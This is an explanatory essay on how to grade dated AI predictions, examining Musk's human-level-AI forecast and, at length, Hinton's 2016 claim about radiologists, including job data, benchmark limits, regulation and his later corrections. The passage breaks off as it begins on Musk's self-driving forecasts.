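# The track record of confident short-deadline AI predictions, from Hinton's radiologists to human-level AI by 2025

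## What a dated AI prediction claims and how it is graded

A dated prediction is a public statement that a specific thing will happen by a stated or calculable date. Over the past decade, prominent researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) have made many of them, setting deadlines for software that reads medical scans better than doctors, driverless cars, programs that write most new code, and machines as intelligent as people. The lead time, or the gap between the statement and its deadline, was sometimes ten years and sometimes six months. Many of those deadlines have passed, but the predictions are often hard to grade because the speaker left out a detail needed to judge them.

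On April 8, 2024, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded the AI company xAI, gave a live interview to Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year* (Morris, 2024) quoted his "guess" that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist "probably around the end of next year". To grade that prediction, people first have to establish its exact words, its deadline, how confident Musk was, and what test would show whether it came true.

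Outlets differ on what Musk said. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Says AI Technology Will Be Smarter Than ‘Any Human’* gives the quotation without "probably". Teslarati's *Elon Musk thinks we’ll have AI smarter than any one human* has "by the end" of the year where Morris has "around the end". A Wall Street Journal article that To Vima republished has Musk saying that AI "could become" smarter than any single human, which is a much weaker claim. A grader who uses the wrong version grades a claim that Musk didn't make. Graders can settle the wording by checking the recording, which the fund released as an episode of its podcast, In Good Company's *Elon Musk*.

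Musk's deadline of "around the end of next year" means roughly December 2025. In the same interview, he also answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He said that if AGI means "smarter than the smartest human", it would come "probably next year, within two years", according to a Reuters report in BusinessLIVE (2024). Two years from the interview is April 2026. A fair grader states both dates rather than choosing the one that suits their case.

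Deadlines matter because predictions very often fail by being early. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field that closes with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, forecast in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The report graded that prediction a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls, but the grade did not change. This is harsh, but as the report put it, "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", and a more lenient grade would make the deadline meaningless.

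Musk's confidence is harder to measure, since "guess" and "probably" aren't numbers. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious* (Tetlock 2016), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has spent decades scoring forecasters, lists "probable" as covering anything from 55 to 90 percent. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* reproduces a poll by Good Judgment, the forecasting firm Tetlock co-founded, in which people put a "fair chance" anywhere between 15 and 75 percent. So we can infer little more from Musk's "probably" than that he thought the thing more likely than not. The exact probability matters because someone who means 60 percent expects to be wrong four times in ten.

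A prediction also needs a resolution criterion, the observation that would settle whether it came true. Musk did not say what AI would be smarter at. An AI could outscore any single person across a broad set of exams and still lose to the best physicist at physics. His words could mean smarter overall or smarter in every field, these could come true years apart, and there is no agreed test for AGI to choose between them. Older technology forecasts have the same problem. Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, said that the iPhone would not win "any significant market share". Shortform's *The Challenge of Measuring Forecast Accuracy* gives the iPhone 42 percent of American smartphones but 6 percent of all mobile phones worldwide, so Ballmer was badly wrong by the first measure and roughly right by the second.

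Musk was still more specific than many pundits. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, complained of commentators who have learned to appear to be making bold predictions without naming any conditions, time frame or likelihood. Musk named a year and a rough likelihood, but he didn't supply a test for whether his prediction had come true.

### Capability and deployment

Many arguments over whether a prediction came true are about whether the speaker predicted capability or deployment. Capability is what an AI system can do under test conditions. Deployment is what people use AI systems for, at what scale, and with what effect on work or health.

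An AI model can outperform experts at a task for years without replacing them. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of board-certified radiologists. It is free and fast, and it runs on consumer hardware. Yet demand for human radiologists is at a record high. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan divides the path from capability to widespread use into four stages: new methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the slower process of people adapting. He warns that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful.

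In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives rough durations for a similar sequence. He argues that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs twenty years or more to spread, hardware needs longer, and a technology reshapes the economy only after more than fifty years of use at scale. Hype has its own, much shorter time scale, and Brooks thinks people make their worst predictions when they switch from one time scale to another.

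Brooks's durations are rules of thumb from examples he picked himself, such as the decades between Unix in 1969 and its descendant Linux running most back-end systems. When a reader suggested that the cycles are getting shorter, Brooks replied that people had thought so in all his examples too. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't settle the question. The distinction holds even if his durations are wrong.

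Speakers run claims about capability and adoption together mostly because ordinary language does. "AI will do the work of an accountant by 2028" combines a claim about software, which an AI researcher may know a great deal about, with a claim about employers, regulators, insurers and clients, on which the researcher may be no better informed than anyone else. Brooks separates the two in his own forecasts. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists three dates for a robot that can find its way around almost any American home: a lab demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Few public predictions are divided this clearly, so the grader has to separate the two claims and grade each one.

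Graders can measure something other than what a prediction claimed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that has AI models check its verdicts, summarizes a 2016 remark by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as a claim that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. It then grades the claim by counting radiologists, which can show whether hospitals replaced them but not whether a model reads scans better than they do.

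### Goals, possibilities and advice

Plenty of statements with dates in them aren't predictions at all, though headlines tend to turn them into predictions.

A goal ("we aim to") reports an intention. Late in 2025 the rocket company Blue Origin announced plans to go from one launch site to three for its short tourist flights. At the end of January 2026 it paused the program for two years to concentrate on the Moon, as Brooks recounts. The company missed its goal because it changed its mind, so the miss is weak evidence of how well anyone there judged the odds. A fair grader asks whether the speaker reached the goal and counts a failure against the plan. But an executive who gives customers or investors a date, and lets them rely on it, has also told them something about what is likely, and calling the date an aim doesn't fully excuse missing it.

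A prediction that "we may see" something is almost impossible to falsify. On Tetlock's list, "might" covers probabilities from 9 to 64 percent, and "could" covers 2 to 56 percent. A speaker who gave an event a 10 percent chance made no mistake if it doesn't happen, and hasn't shown much foresight if it does. A grader can still record whether the event happened, but shouldn't use the result to judge the speaker. A prediction with a number, such as "a 30 percent chance by 2027", can be grouped with other 30 percent predictions and scored as part of that group.

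Advice should be graded by what would have happened to the people who took it, so it can fail even if the prediction behind it is correct. Hinton's best-known line on radiology was that people should stop training radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates the prediction in it (AI would take over the diagnostic task) from the prescription (stop training). The prediction fell within Hinton's expertise, but the prescription depended on much that was outside it, including what radiologists do besides diagnosis.

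Retelling blurs this further. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, presents Hinton's remark as a declaration that the profession was finished. *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, a December 2025 essay, objects to a New York Times article that also treats the remark as a confident forecast about jobs.

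### Base rates, reference classes and calibration

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in their final semester at the University of Waterloo when they would hand in their theses. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days. They took an average of 55.5 days, excluding four who still hadn't finished two semesters later. About 30 percent finished within their best estimate.

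That 30 percent is a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened or similar claims have come true in the past. The students are the reference class, the past cases used to calculate the base rate. A sensible supervisor starts at 30 percent and adjusts for what she knows about this student, who may, for example, have only the bibliography left to do.

People disagree about which reference class to use. The supervisor could look at all theses or at this student's own record with deadlines. Buehler and colleagues point out that past cases can seem too different from one another to compare usefully. Morris judged Musk's guess by Musk's own record, noting that his forecasts are often too early, especially when he has a product to sell. Musk had predicted that SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck arrived more than two years after the date he gave. Another grader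 might use all past forecasts of human-level AI, whoever made them, which could give a different base rate.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. About 90 percent of the claims a person makes at 90 percent confidence should come true. The Waterloo students were also poorly calibrated. When they were asked to predict when they would finish if everything went "as poorly as it possibly could", nearly all of them should have finished by the date they gave, but fewer than half did.

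One failed "probably" doesn't show that a forecaster is overconfident, just as one late thesis wouldn't have shown that students tend to underestimate how long they will take. Showing overconfidence takes many claims, though a near-certainty that fails is stronger evidence, which is another reason to get the exact wording right. The students who predicted a longer wait did tend to take longer. People whose predictions are consistently too early can still be useful guides to what will come first.

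### The four verdicts

A prediction is met if everything the speaker specified happened by the deadline. It is missed if the deadline passed without the main event, even if that event happened later. Until the deadline, it is still open. In mid-2026, however, Brooks marked seven of his own predictions, with dates from 2026 to 2028, as already decided. These early verdicts are themselves forecasts, though he may well be right about all seven.

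The troublesome grade is "partly met", which the State of AI Report uses when a forecast had the right direction but failed a specific condition, because the event was the wrong size, involved a different company, or fell just short of the threshold. The report forecast, for example, that a backlash against data centers would affect the 2026 American elections. Opposition to data centers did become a campaign issue, but the report graded the forecast partly met because it had also predicted an effect on the results.

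A generous grader can hide failures by calling them partly met. Of the ten forecasts the report made in 2025, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses. That is a success rate of 20 percent, or 45 percent with half credit for partials. The report grades its own forecasts and tells readers to be suspicious of the partials. It also gives a reason for each verdict and never edits the original wording, and both practices are worth copying. A verdict of partly met should always name the condition that failed.

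Fixed wording also protects against a change in what the words mean. When Brooks made his predictions in 2018, "flying car" meant a vehicle that could drive on roads and fly. People now use the term for electric helicopters with several rotors and no wheels. Brooks rightly doesn't accept these as the flying cars that were promised.

### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

AI Forecast Ledger aims to log "the loudest" public predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five, and one had come true. The State of AI Report had graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 full hits, or 48 percent. Five cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the two lists contain different kinds of claim, but how the predictions were chosen matters at least as much. A prediction often becomes famous because it failed. Ballmer's line about the iPhone regularly tops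 lists of the worst technology predictions, but no list includes a colleague who said at the time that the phone would probably sell quite well.

Radiology, driverless cars and the other well-known cases are a selected sample. They can show how particular predictions went wrong, and sometimes why, but not what share of confident AI predictions fail, because nobody counted the ones that came true and drew no attention. To measure that share, someone has to list the predictions before the results are in. The State of AI Report does this, but its 48 percent figure covers only one team's one-year forecasts, most of them for events the team considered unlikely.

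## Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton is a University of Toronto computer scientist whose research on neural networks led to much of today's AI. In 2016 he spoke at a Toronto conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. According to the data science podcast Data Skeptic, he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that is "already over the edge of the cliff" but hasn't looked down yet, and said, "People should stop training radiologists now." Within five years, he said, deep learning (training large neural networks on examples, in this case scans) "is going to do better than radiologists", because it would get much more experience than they could. He called this "just completely obvious", but added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

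This wording comes from *Is the Singularity Near*, a page by a mostly retired radiologist on a teaching website about MRI. A radiology resident quotes the same line about ten years in The New Republic. Many retellings leave out the ten-year figure. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* mentions only five years, as does the New York Times report that Malaysia's The Star ran as *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon*. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* says he predicted that AI would do everything a radiologist does within five years, a much bigger claim than the one he made on stage.

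Besides advising people to stop training radiologists, Hinton predicted that deep learning would read scans better than radiologists by late 2021, or by late 2026 if it took ten years. He never said outright that radiologists would lose their jobs, but he implied it by comparing them to a coyote that has already run off a cliff.

Even readers who remember that Hinton allowed ten years can overstate his claim about capability. A contributor to the forum thread *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took the forecast to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, apart from any legal requirement for a doctor. This interpretation extends Hinton's claim about reading scans to the radiologist's whole job.

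Whether the advice was sound depended heavily on which deadline was right. Training in radiology often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have finished around 2021 or 2022, close to the five-year deadline. If the change took ten years, she would have had four or five years of useful work first, which hospitals would have lost if she had not trained.

Hinton had personal reasons to want better medical imaging. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports that his first wife had died of ovarian cancer and that his second wife also had cancer. As an example of what deep learning could fix, he described more than one radiologist measuring an irregular tumor over several months.

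Few people in AI seem to have argued with Hinton. Richard Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, two other leading AI researchers, were on stage with him, and Gans, who found the argument compelling, recalls no pushback. The resident in The New Republic remembers the late 2010s as full of articles announcing the end of radiology. In 2022, *Is the Singularity Near*, written by a radiologist, pointed out that the profession had not become obsolete. Even so, he had "no doubt" that computers would read scans faster and more accurately than the best radiologists within another decade, so he accepted Hinton's capability claim and moved the deadline to about 2032. John Mongan, a radiologist and AI expert at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

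### What happened to the jobs

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent over the ten years to 2026, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Radiology Business reports that the Mayo Clinic in Rochester, Minnesota, increased its radiology staff by 55 percent between 2016 and 2025, to 400. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply to grow by another 26 percent over the next thirty years, or a little under 1 percent a year.

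The number of training places has grown too. Most American doctors enter a specialty through the Match, a national system that pairs applicants with training programs every March. The table combines official Match results published by AuntMinnie (2026) with earlier applicant numbers from Radiology Business's *Match Day 2025* (2025).

| Year | Diagnostic radiology places | Unfilled | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
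| 2023 | 1,149 | 0 | 2,014 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 4 | 1,880 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 19 | 1,759 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 25 | 1,741 |

The count of places leaves out a few dozen each year for doctors who have already done some residency training. The last column counts only applicants to programs that begin in the second year after medical school, but these programs have most of the places.

Totals that include interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, are harder to compare. Radiology Business gave 1,451 places for 2025, and its *Match Day 2026* (2026) gives 1,478, supposedly a 5 percent increase. The second total is less than 2 percent higher than the first, so the two counts probably cover different kinds of post, though both show growth.

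Employers are struggling to hire. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites 7,469 active job postings for radiologists in May 2026, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. The count comes from RadBoard.io, a recruiting platform with a commercial interest in the shortage, but it is consistent with what the training programs are doing.

Radiologists' pay has risen, though estimates of its level differ. In a Medscape study, the average radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. Mousa puts average income in 2025 at $520,000, more than 48 percent above 2015. Comparing Medscape's 2025 figure with Mousa's 2015 figure would give an increase that neither source supports.

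Caseloads rose 25 percent between 2018 and early 2025, according to a study in the Journal of the American College of Radiology that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. Some of the extra demand has little to do with AI, because Americans got older and more of them had health insurance. These trends would have helped radiologists regardless of AI, so full employment in radiology isn't evidence that AI creates jobs for them.

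Some imaging departments are short of technologists, who take the images, rather than radiologists, who interpret them. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026), a commentary with Patrick O'Donnell, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer radiologic technologists than a labor market of its size would normally have. Hinton's forecast was about radiologists, so this shortage has no bearing on it.

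The forecast's implied claim about jobs was wrong at both deadlines. The United States had more radiologists in 2026 than in 2016, and hospitals could not find as many as they wanted.

### Whether AI reads scans better

The capability claim held up much better, at least at first. CheXNet, the pneumonia detector that beat a panel of radiologists, came out a year after Hinton spoke. Its developers had trained it on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Companies such as Lunit, Aidoc and Qure.ai have since released models that together detect hundreds of diseases and beat radiologists on benchmarks, which are standardized performance tests. By 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had cleared more than 700 radiology models, according to Mousa. If "do better than radiologists" means scoring higher on a test for one disease, Hinton was right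 years before his deadline.

Models tend to perform worse in hospitals than on benchmarks. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from outside the hospital that supplied its training data. Sometimes the model has learned quirks of its training set because its developers made an avoidable mistake. Other drops are harder to prevent because hospitals use different equipment and record their data differently. Developers often don't discover the problem before a model goes on sale. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of testing sites, 38 percent had been tested on data from only one hospital.

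The training images are also unusually easy. Developers typically keep scans whose diagnosis two or three experts agree on or a laboratory has confirmed, and they discard images that are dark, blurred or taken from an odd angle. The model therefore learns from the cases that doctors already handle best. In a 2022 study that Mousa describes, a pneumonia model did worse when the disease was mild or when another lung condition looked similar. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding because they leave bright streaks on the image, a mistake a human reader would avoid by knowing that the patient has had an operation.

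Benchmarks can also give a misleading picture of doctors' skill. Researchers compared how well 27 mammographers read a standard test set with how well they read films from real screening, and found almost no correlation. A model that beats doctors on a test set may have beaten them at a task that poorly predicts how they perform at work.

#### The mammography software of the 1990s

Radiology had already adopted one kind of image-reading software before Hinton's forecast. In the 1990s companies developed computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a doctor to check. In trials, doctors who used the software were more accurate than those who didn't. The FDA approved it in 1998, and in 2001 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to pay for its use. Radiologists got $7 more for a screening mammogram if they used it. By 2010 clinicians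 were using the software to help read about 74 percent of American mammograms.

The results in ordinary clinics were poor. Researchers analyzed 430,000 screening mammograms taken between 1998 and 2002 from 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Seven of the clinics had adopted the software. It flagged more images, and doctors there did 20 percent more biopsies, but they found no more cancer than before. Other large studies had similar results. A second human reader did better than the software, finding more cancers while slightly reducing the number of women called back for further tests. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software's use in 2018.

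One explanation is that doctors relied too much on the software. In a 2004 trial, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with the computer's prompts and found barely half of the cancers. Another group read the same films without prompts and found 68 percent. The groups were made up of different doctors, which may explain some of the gap, but the gap was widest for cancers the software had missed. Many doctors seem to have taken the absence of a prompt to mean the film was clean. A 2011 review found that when a system gave wrong guidance, clinicians were 26 percent more likely to make a wrong decision than colleagues working unaided.

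That software was far cruder than deep learning, so we can't judge from its failure how well a current model reads a mammogram. I would expect current models to be better, as would nearly everyone in the field. But combining a machine with a doctor is still a problem. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford University's center for AI in medical imaging, explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* that even a model more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a person wouldn't. The radiologist then has to find the few wrong decisions in a long run of correct ones.

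Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* puts the average human error rate on diagnostic images at 3 to 5 percent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide. A model doesn't have to be perfect to improve on that rate, but it does have to make fewer errors on the scans that radiologists actually receive, including the unusual ones.

The capability claim has been partly met so far. Models beat radiologists at finding particular diseases under test conditions, and the first to do so came well before 2021. The claim has not been met for breadth, because hospitals don't have software that reads the whole range of a radiologist's scans more accurately than the radiologist does. A radiologist who commented on Mousa's essay said the tools help with tedious jobs such as finding lung nodules or rib fractures but are nowhere near complex, big-picture diagnosis.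 Hinton seems to agree about the timing, since in June 2026, a few months before his ten years ran out, he still said that AI would read nearly all scans at some point in the future.

### Why better reading did not cut jobs

Most radiology models look for only one finding in one type of image, so a model that detects lung nodules on a chest CT (a detailed three-dimensional X-ray) won't flag a broken rib. Mousa explains that a hospital wanting software to read its scans without a radiologist would need dozens of models to cover even a modest part of a radiologist's day, and somebody would have to choose the right one for each question. Some platforms run many models together, but they produce a list of separate answers and don't describe the image as a whole.

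Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 percent of radiology AI models but only a minority of the imaging that American hospitals do. Developers have made few products for the spine, the thyroid or the blood vessels, partly because training a model requires many labeled examples and some scans are rare. Ultrasound is difficult because operators take the images from many angles with no standard view.

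The hospital would also need permission, and the FDA requires more of software that works alone than of software that assists a doctor. The maker of an assistive tool has to show that the tool matches those already on the market. The maker of an autonomous tool must also show that the tool will refuse any scan it can't handle, such as a blurred image or one from an unfamiliar scanner. The stricter standard makes sense because a hidden defect could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed.

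IDx-DR, which screens for eye damage from diabetes, is one of the few tools to have met that standard. It may examine only adults who have not already been diagnosed with the condition. It needs two photographs of a set resolution, centered on a particular part of the retina, and if glare or poor focus makes them unusable, it must stop and refer the patient to a specialist. This is a much narrower task than a radiologist's, which includes reading whatever scans the emergency department sends. Developers also need new approval when they retrain a model, so the tools on sale tend to lag behind the best models available.

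Even if the FDA approved a program, the hospital's insurer might refuse to cover its use. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. Many policies now cover only scans that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". The company behind IDx-DR avoided this problem by accepting liability itself, provided that the clinic follows the approved instructions.

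Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people on low incomes) pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A hospital that removed the physician would lose the payment, even if the software was excellent. Payment can strongly influence what hospitals use. Most clinics adopted the mammography software when Medicare paid extra for it, though it did patients little good.

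Given all this, it isn't surprising that hospitals have used AI sparingly. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists used AI. In a 2025 survey, only 19 percent of respondents who had begun testing or using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success.

Even if software took over the reading of scans, radiologists would have other work, because reading scans is only one of their tasks. They also supervise scans, decide how to perform them, discuss results with other doctors and sometimes with patients, and teach. In *Prediction Machines*, a book written soon after Hinton's talk, Gans and his co-authors listed the tasks that would remain for people. They would still have to choose the image, use images during procedures, interpret the machine's output, train machines on new technology, and overrule the machine when they had information it lacked. But Gans and his co-authors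 thought that other specialists might take over this work, or that hospitals might create a new job that combined radiology with pathology, the examination of tissue samples.

The tools in use today mostly save time. A Mayo Clinic radiologist shown in The Star helped develop one that saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. Rad AI, founded by former radiologist Jeff Chang, makes software that writes the conclusions section of reports, and the company claims it saves close to an hour a shift. Chang, who used to read 150 to 200 studies a night, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the idea of AI replacing radiologists never made much sense. He has a commercial interest in that view because he sells software to radiologists, but he also knows the job.

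#### More scans

If radiologists work faster, hospitals could employ fewer of them, or doctors could order more scans. Economists call demand elastic when it responds strongly to a fall in price, and shorter waits can increase demand in the same way.

Mousa's main example is the switch from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27 percent for plain X-rays and 98 percent for CT within a year of the change. For emergency patients who had gone home, the typical time to produce an X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38 after hospitals went digital. Doctors have more reason to order imaging when they get the results sooner. Whole-body CT, once reserved for exceptional injuries, became a common choice. Across the United States, imaging per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60 percent between 2000 and 2008, and visits to doctors didn't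 rise nearly enough to explain the increase. Mousa says that no radiologists were laid off.

Elastic demand preserves jobs only if the number of scans grows at least as fast as each radiologist's output. If radiologists read twice as many scans an hour, hospitals need the same number of reading hours only if the number of scans doubles. A 60 percent increase in scans is more than enough to absorb the 27 percent gain on plain X-rays, but not nearly enough to absorb the 98 percent gain on CT. (CT may well have grown faster than imaging as a whole, and other hospitals may have gained less than Vancouver's.) If a model let one radiologist do the work of ten, keeping them all busy would take ten times as many scans, and at some point doctors would run out of useful scans to order.

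It's also unclear how much of the recent growth in scans is due to AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes some of it to AI making imaging cheaper and faster. But if about half of radiologists weren't using AI at all in 2024, it probably explains only a small part of the 25 percent rise in caseloads since 2018. I think elastic demand is a good reason to expect radiologists to keep their jobs if AI makes them modestly faster, but they have kept them so far mainly because the software still can't do most of the reading, and hospitals can't easily use it without a radiologist when it can.

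This limits what we can learn from radiology about other jobs. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine, whose survival means that the air is safe. Since radiologists looked so exposed to AI, he takes how well they are doing as a reason to worry less about everyone else. But we haven't yet seen what happens to radiologists when software can read nearly everything and hospitals are free to use it. Automation has gone much further where such barriers are lower. Mousa notes that machines make 94 percent of content moderation decisions on Facebook and 98 percent on Instagram.

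### How much of the job is reading scans

The claim that radiologists spend most of their time on work other than interpreting images is based largely on one figure. Researchers followed staff radiologists at three hospitals in 2012 and found that they spent 36 percent of their time on interpretation. Mousa concludes that diagnosis takes up a minority of a radiologist's time.

A reader of her essay objected that, in the breakdown, talking to colleagues came to only 17.8 percent. Most of the remainder was teaching and interventional procedures, which many radiologists don't do. The total also included meals and personal time, which aren't work that AI would take over.

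The objection makes a big difference to the result. Interpretation took 36.4 percent of the recorded time, conversation 17.8 percent, and everything else 45.8 percent. If we count only interpretation and conversation, interpretation's share rises to 67 percent. That excludes too much, since some of the other work, such as overseeing scans, is a normal part of the job. But we need to exclude only about 27 percent of the recorded time to push interpretation above half. For a radiologist who neither teaches nor performs procedures, the reader is probably right that most of the work is interpretation.

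Teaching is an odd thing to count as protection from AI, because the people radiologists teach are future radiologists. If hospitals took Hinton's advice and stopped training them, that part of the job would disappear too.

A November 2026 study in NEJM AI gives a very different number. Dan Zeltzer and colleagues sorted about $45 billion in 2023 Medicare payments to 589,648 doctors by whether the service required a doctor's physical presence. In diagnostic radiology, 96 percent of the payments were for services with no physical barrier to automation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *هل ينجو الجَراح من الذكاء الاصطناعي بينما يواجه طبيب الأشعة خطر الاستبدال؟*. The figure was 7 percent in dermatology and 10 percent in orthopedic surgery.

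The two numbers are compatible because the 36 percent is a share of time, including time that earns no fee, while the 96 percent is a share of money. A phone call to a surgeon about a scan takes time but isn't normally billed separately. The newspaper also stresses that the researchers didn't test whether any AI system could do this work safely. Their figure shows that diagnostic radiologists, unlike surgeons, have little physical work to protect them if software becomes good enough.

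Neither number is enough to determine how many radiologists a hospital would need. If software took over all the reading and the number of scans stayed the same, a hospital where reading took 36 percent of radiologists' time could in principle manage with about two thirds of them, and one where it took two thirds of their time could manage with a third. Herpfer thinks that doctors would spend longer on their other tasks. Some would, and patients might benefit, but a hospital under pressure to cut costs could employ fewer radiologists instead. Radiologists' other duties make it hard to eliminate the profession, but their numbers could still fall.

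### Whether the forecast put students off

Forecasts can do harm even when nobody acts on them officially. The New Republic's resident, who was in college in 2016, called Hinton's words consequential. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, told Quiroz-Gutierrez she worries that talk of AI will discourage medical students and worsen the shortage.

Some evidence suggests that the number of applicants dipped at about the right time. According to the APDR, the association of American radiology program directors, diagnostic radiology had 55 places for every 100 applicants in 2018 and 64 in 2020. Places grew by only 4 percent over those two years, so the number of applicants must have fallen by roughly a tenth. Unfilled places rose from 10 to 35.

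That is what we would expect if Hinton had frightened students away, but they might have stayed away for some other reason. The series starts in 2018, after he spoke, so it can't show how popular radiology was beforehand. If he did frighten them, the effect had passed by 2023, when there were two applicants for every place and every place was filled.

Applications have fallen again since then. Francis Deng, a radiologist at Johns Hopkins University who studies the Match, guessed at two reasons in Radiology Business in 2025. The competition for places may have put off weaker candidates, and uncertainty about how AI would affect the specialty may have put off students, especially once chatbots could interpret images. He expected applications to recover when students noticed that places were easier to get. Applications fell again in 2026, but only by about 1 percent.

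In a rough comparison using the APDR's preliminary figures for 2026, applicants to diagnostic radiology were down 15.5 percent from 2023, while applicants to all specialties were down about 2 percent, so something about radiology was putting people off. In the latest year, though, applicants fell 3.8 percent in radiology and 6 percent across all specialties. Both of Deng's explanations fit these numbers, and nobody seems to have asked students who chose another specialty which one applied to them. If AI is part of the reason, recent models are more likely to be the cause than Hinton's 2016 remark, which students heard about in high school.

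Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was bad, and much worse than his forecast about the technology. Training programs offered about 9,200 places in diagnostic radiology between 2018 and 2025 and filled nearly all of them. Without those doctors, today's shortage would be far more severe.

### What Hinton says now

According to *Is the Singularity Near*, Hinton learned within months of the talk how much radiologists do besides interpreting images, and changed his position substantially.

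His best-known correction came in May 2025, when he told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected AI and radiologists together to interpret most medical images, which would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient in addition to improving accuracy", according to AuntMinnie. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* takes this as an admission that he had focused too narrowly on images.

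Hinton's capability claim can fairly be defended as a claim about reading scans, since "do better than radiologists" can easily mean better at that task. But this doesn't justify his advice to stop training radiologists, because a hospital that follows it loses people who do the whole job.

He gave a fuller account in a June 2026 interview with Big Technology, which a transcript site published as *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He offered two reasons for his mistake. First, he had assumed that reading scans faster would mean fewer radiologists, but demand for health care is elastic, so it meant more scans. Second, he hadn't known what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student who, Hinton said, only interpreted scans and had gone into radiology because he didn't particularly like people.

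The second reason is more convincing. Hinton had generalized from one unusual man. The first reason is sound economics, but it explains the past decade only if AI has already made reading scans much cheaper, and hospitals haven't used AI enough for that.

Hinton also remembered his forecast as harsher than it was. He told the interviewer he had predicted that radiologists wouldn't be reading scans in about five years, which leaves out the ten years and changes "do better" to "replace". He also said he hadn't thought of it as a public statement, because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". Both may be honest mistakes. In the 2016 talk he mentioned saying the same thing at a hospital, where it "didn't go down too well", so he had probably made the forecast at least twice.

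When the interviewer suggested that he had simply been early, Hinton agreed that he was "way early". He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, though hospitals may consult a radiologist in a few very tricky cases. He argued that AI will improve because it can learn from far more scans than any person could see, while radiologists won't get better. He said radiologists will still do other things, such as discussing treatment with patients, but he didn't know for sure whether there would be more or fewer of them.

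This forecast is stronger than the one he gave the New York Times a year earlier, in which radiologists would still help interpret most images. It is also more careful than the 2016 version because it separates the reading of scans from the number of jobs, but he gave no date for it.

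## Driverless cars promised year after year

Elon Musk has been predicting since 2013 that Tesla's cars would soon drive themselves, usually giving a date. He has made dozens of these forecasts, compared with Hinton's one famous forecast about radiologists, so his record shows how a forecaster responds when a deadline passes.

In September 2013 Elon Musk told the Financial Times that Tesla should be able to automate 90 percent of miles driven within three years, according to Dennin's timeline in *Tesla Autonomy Day*. A year later he thought the technology for a fully autonomous car was five or six years away. By December 2015 he had shortened his estimate, telling Korosec (2015) in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, "I think we will have complete autonomy in approximately two years."

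That forecast had an unusually clear test for success. The car had to handle all the driving for a whole trip, with a lower chance of an accident than a human driver. Musk separately expected regulators to need at least another year, so regulatory delay doesn't excuse missing the first date, which was for the technology alone.

### The coast-to-coast drive

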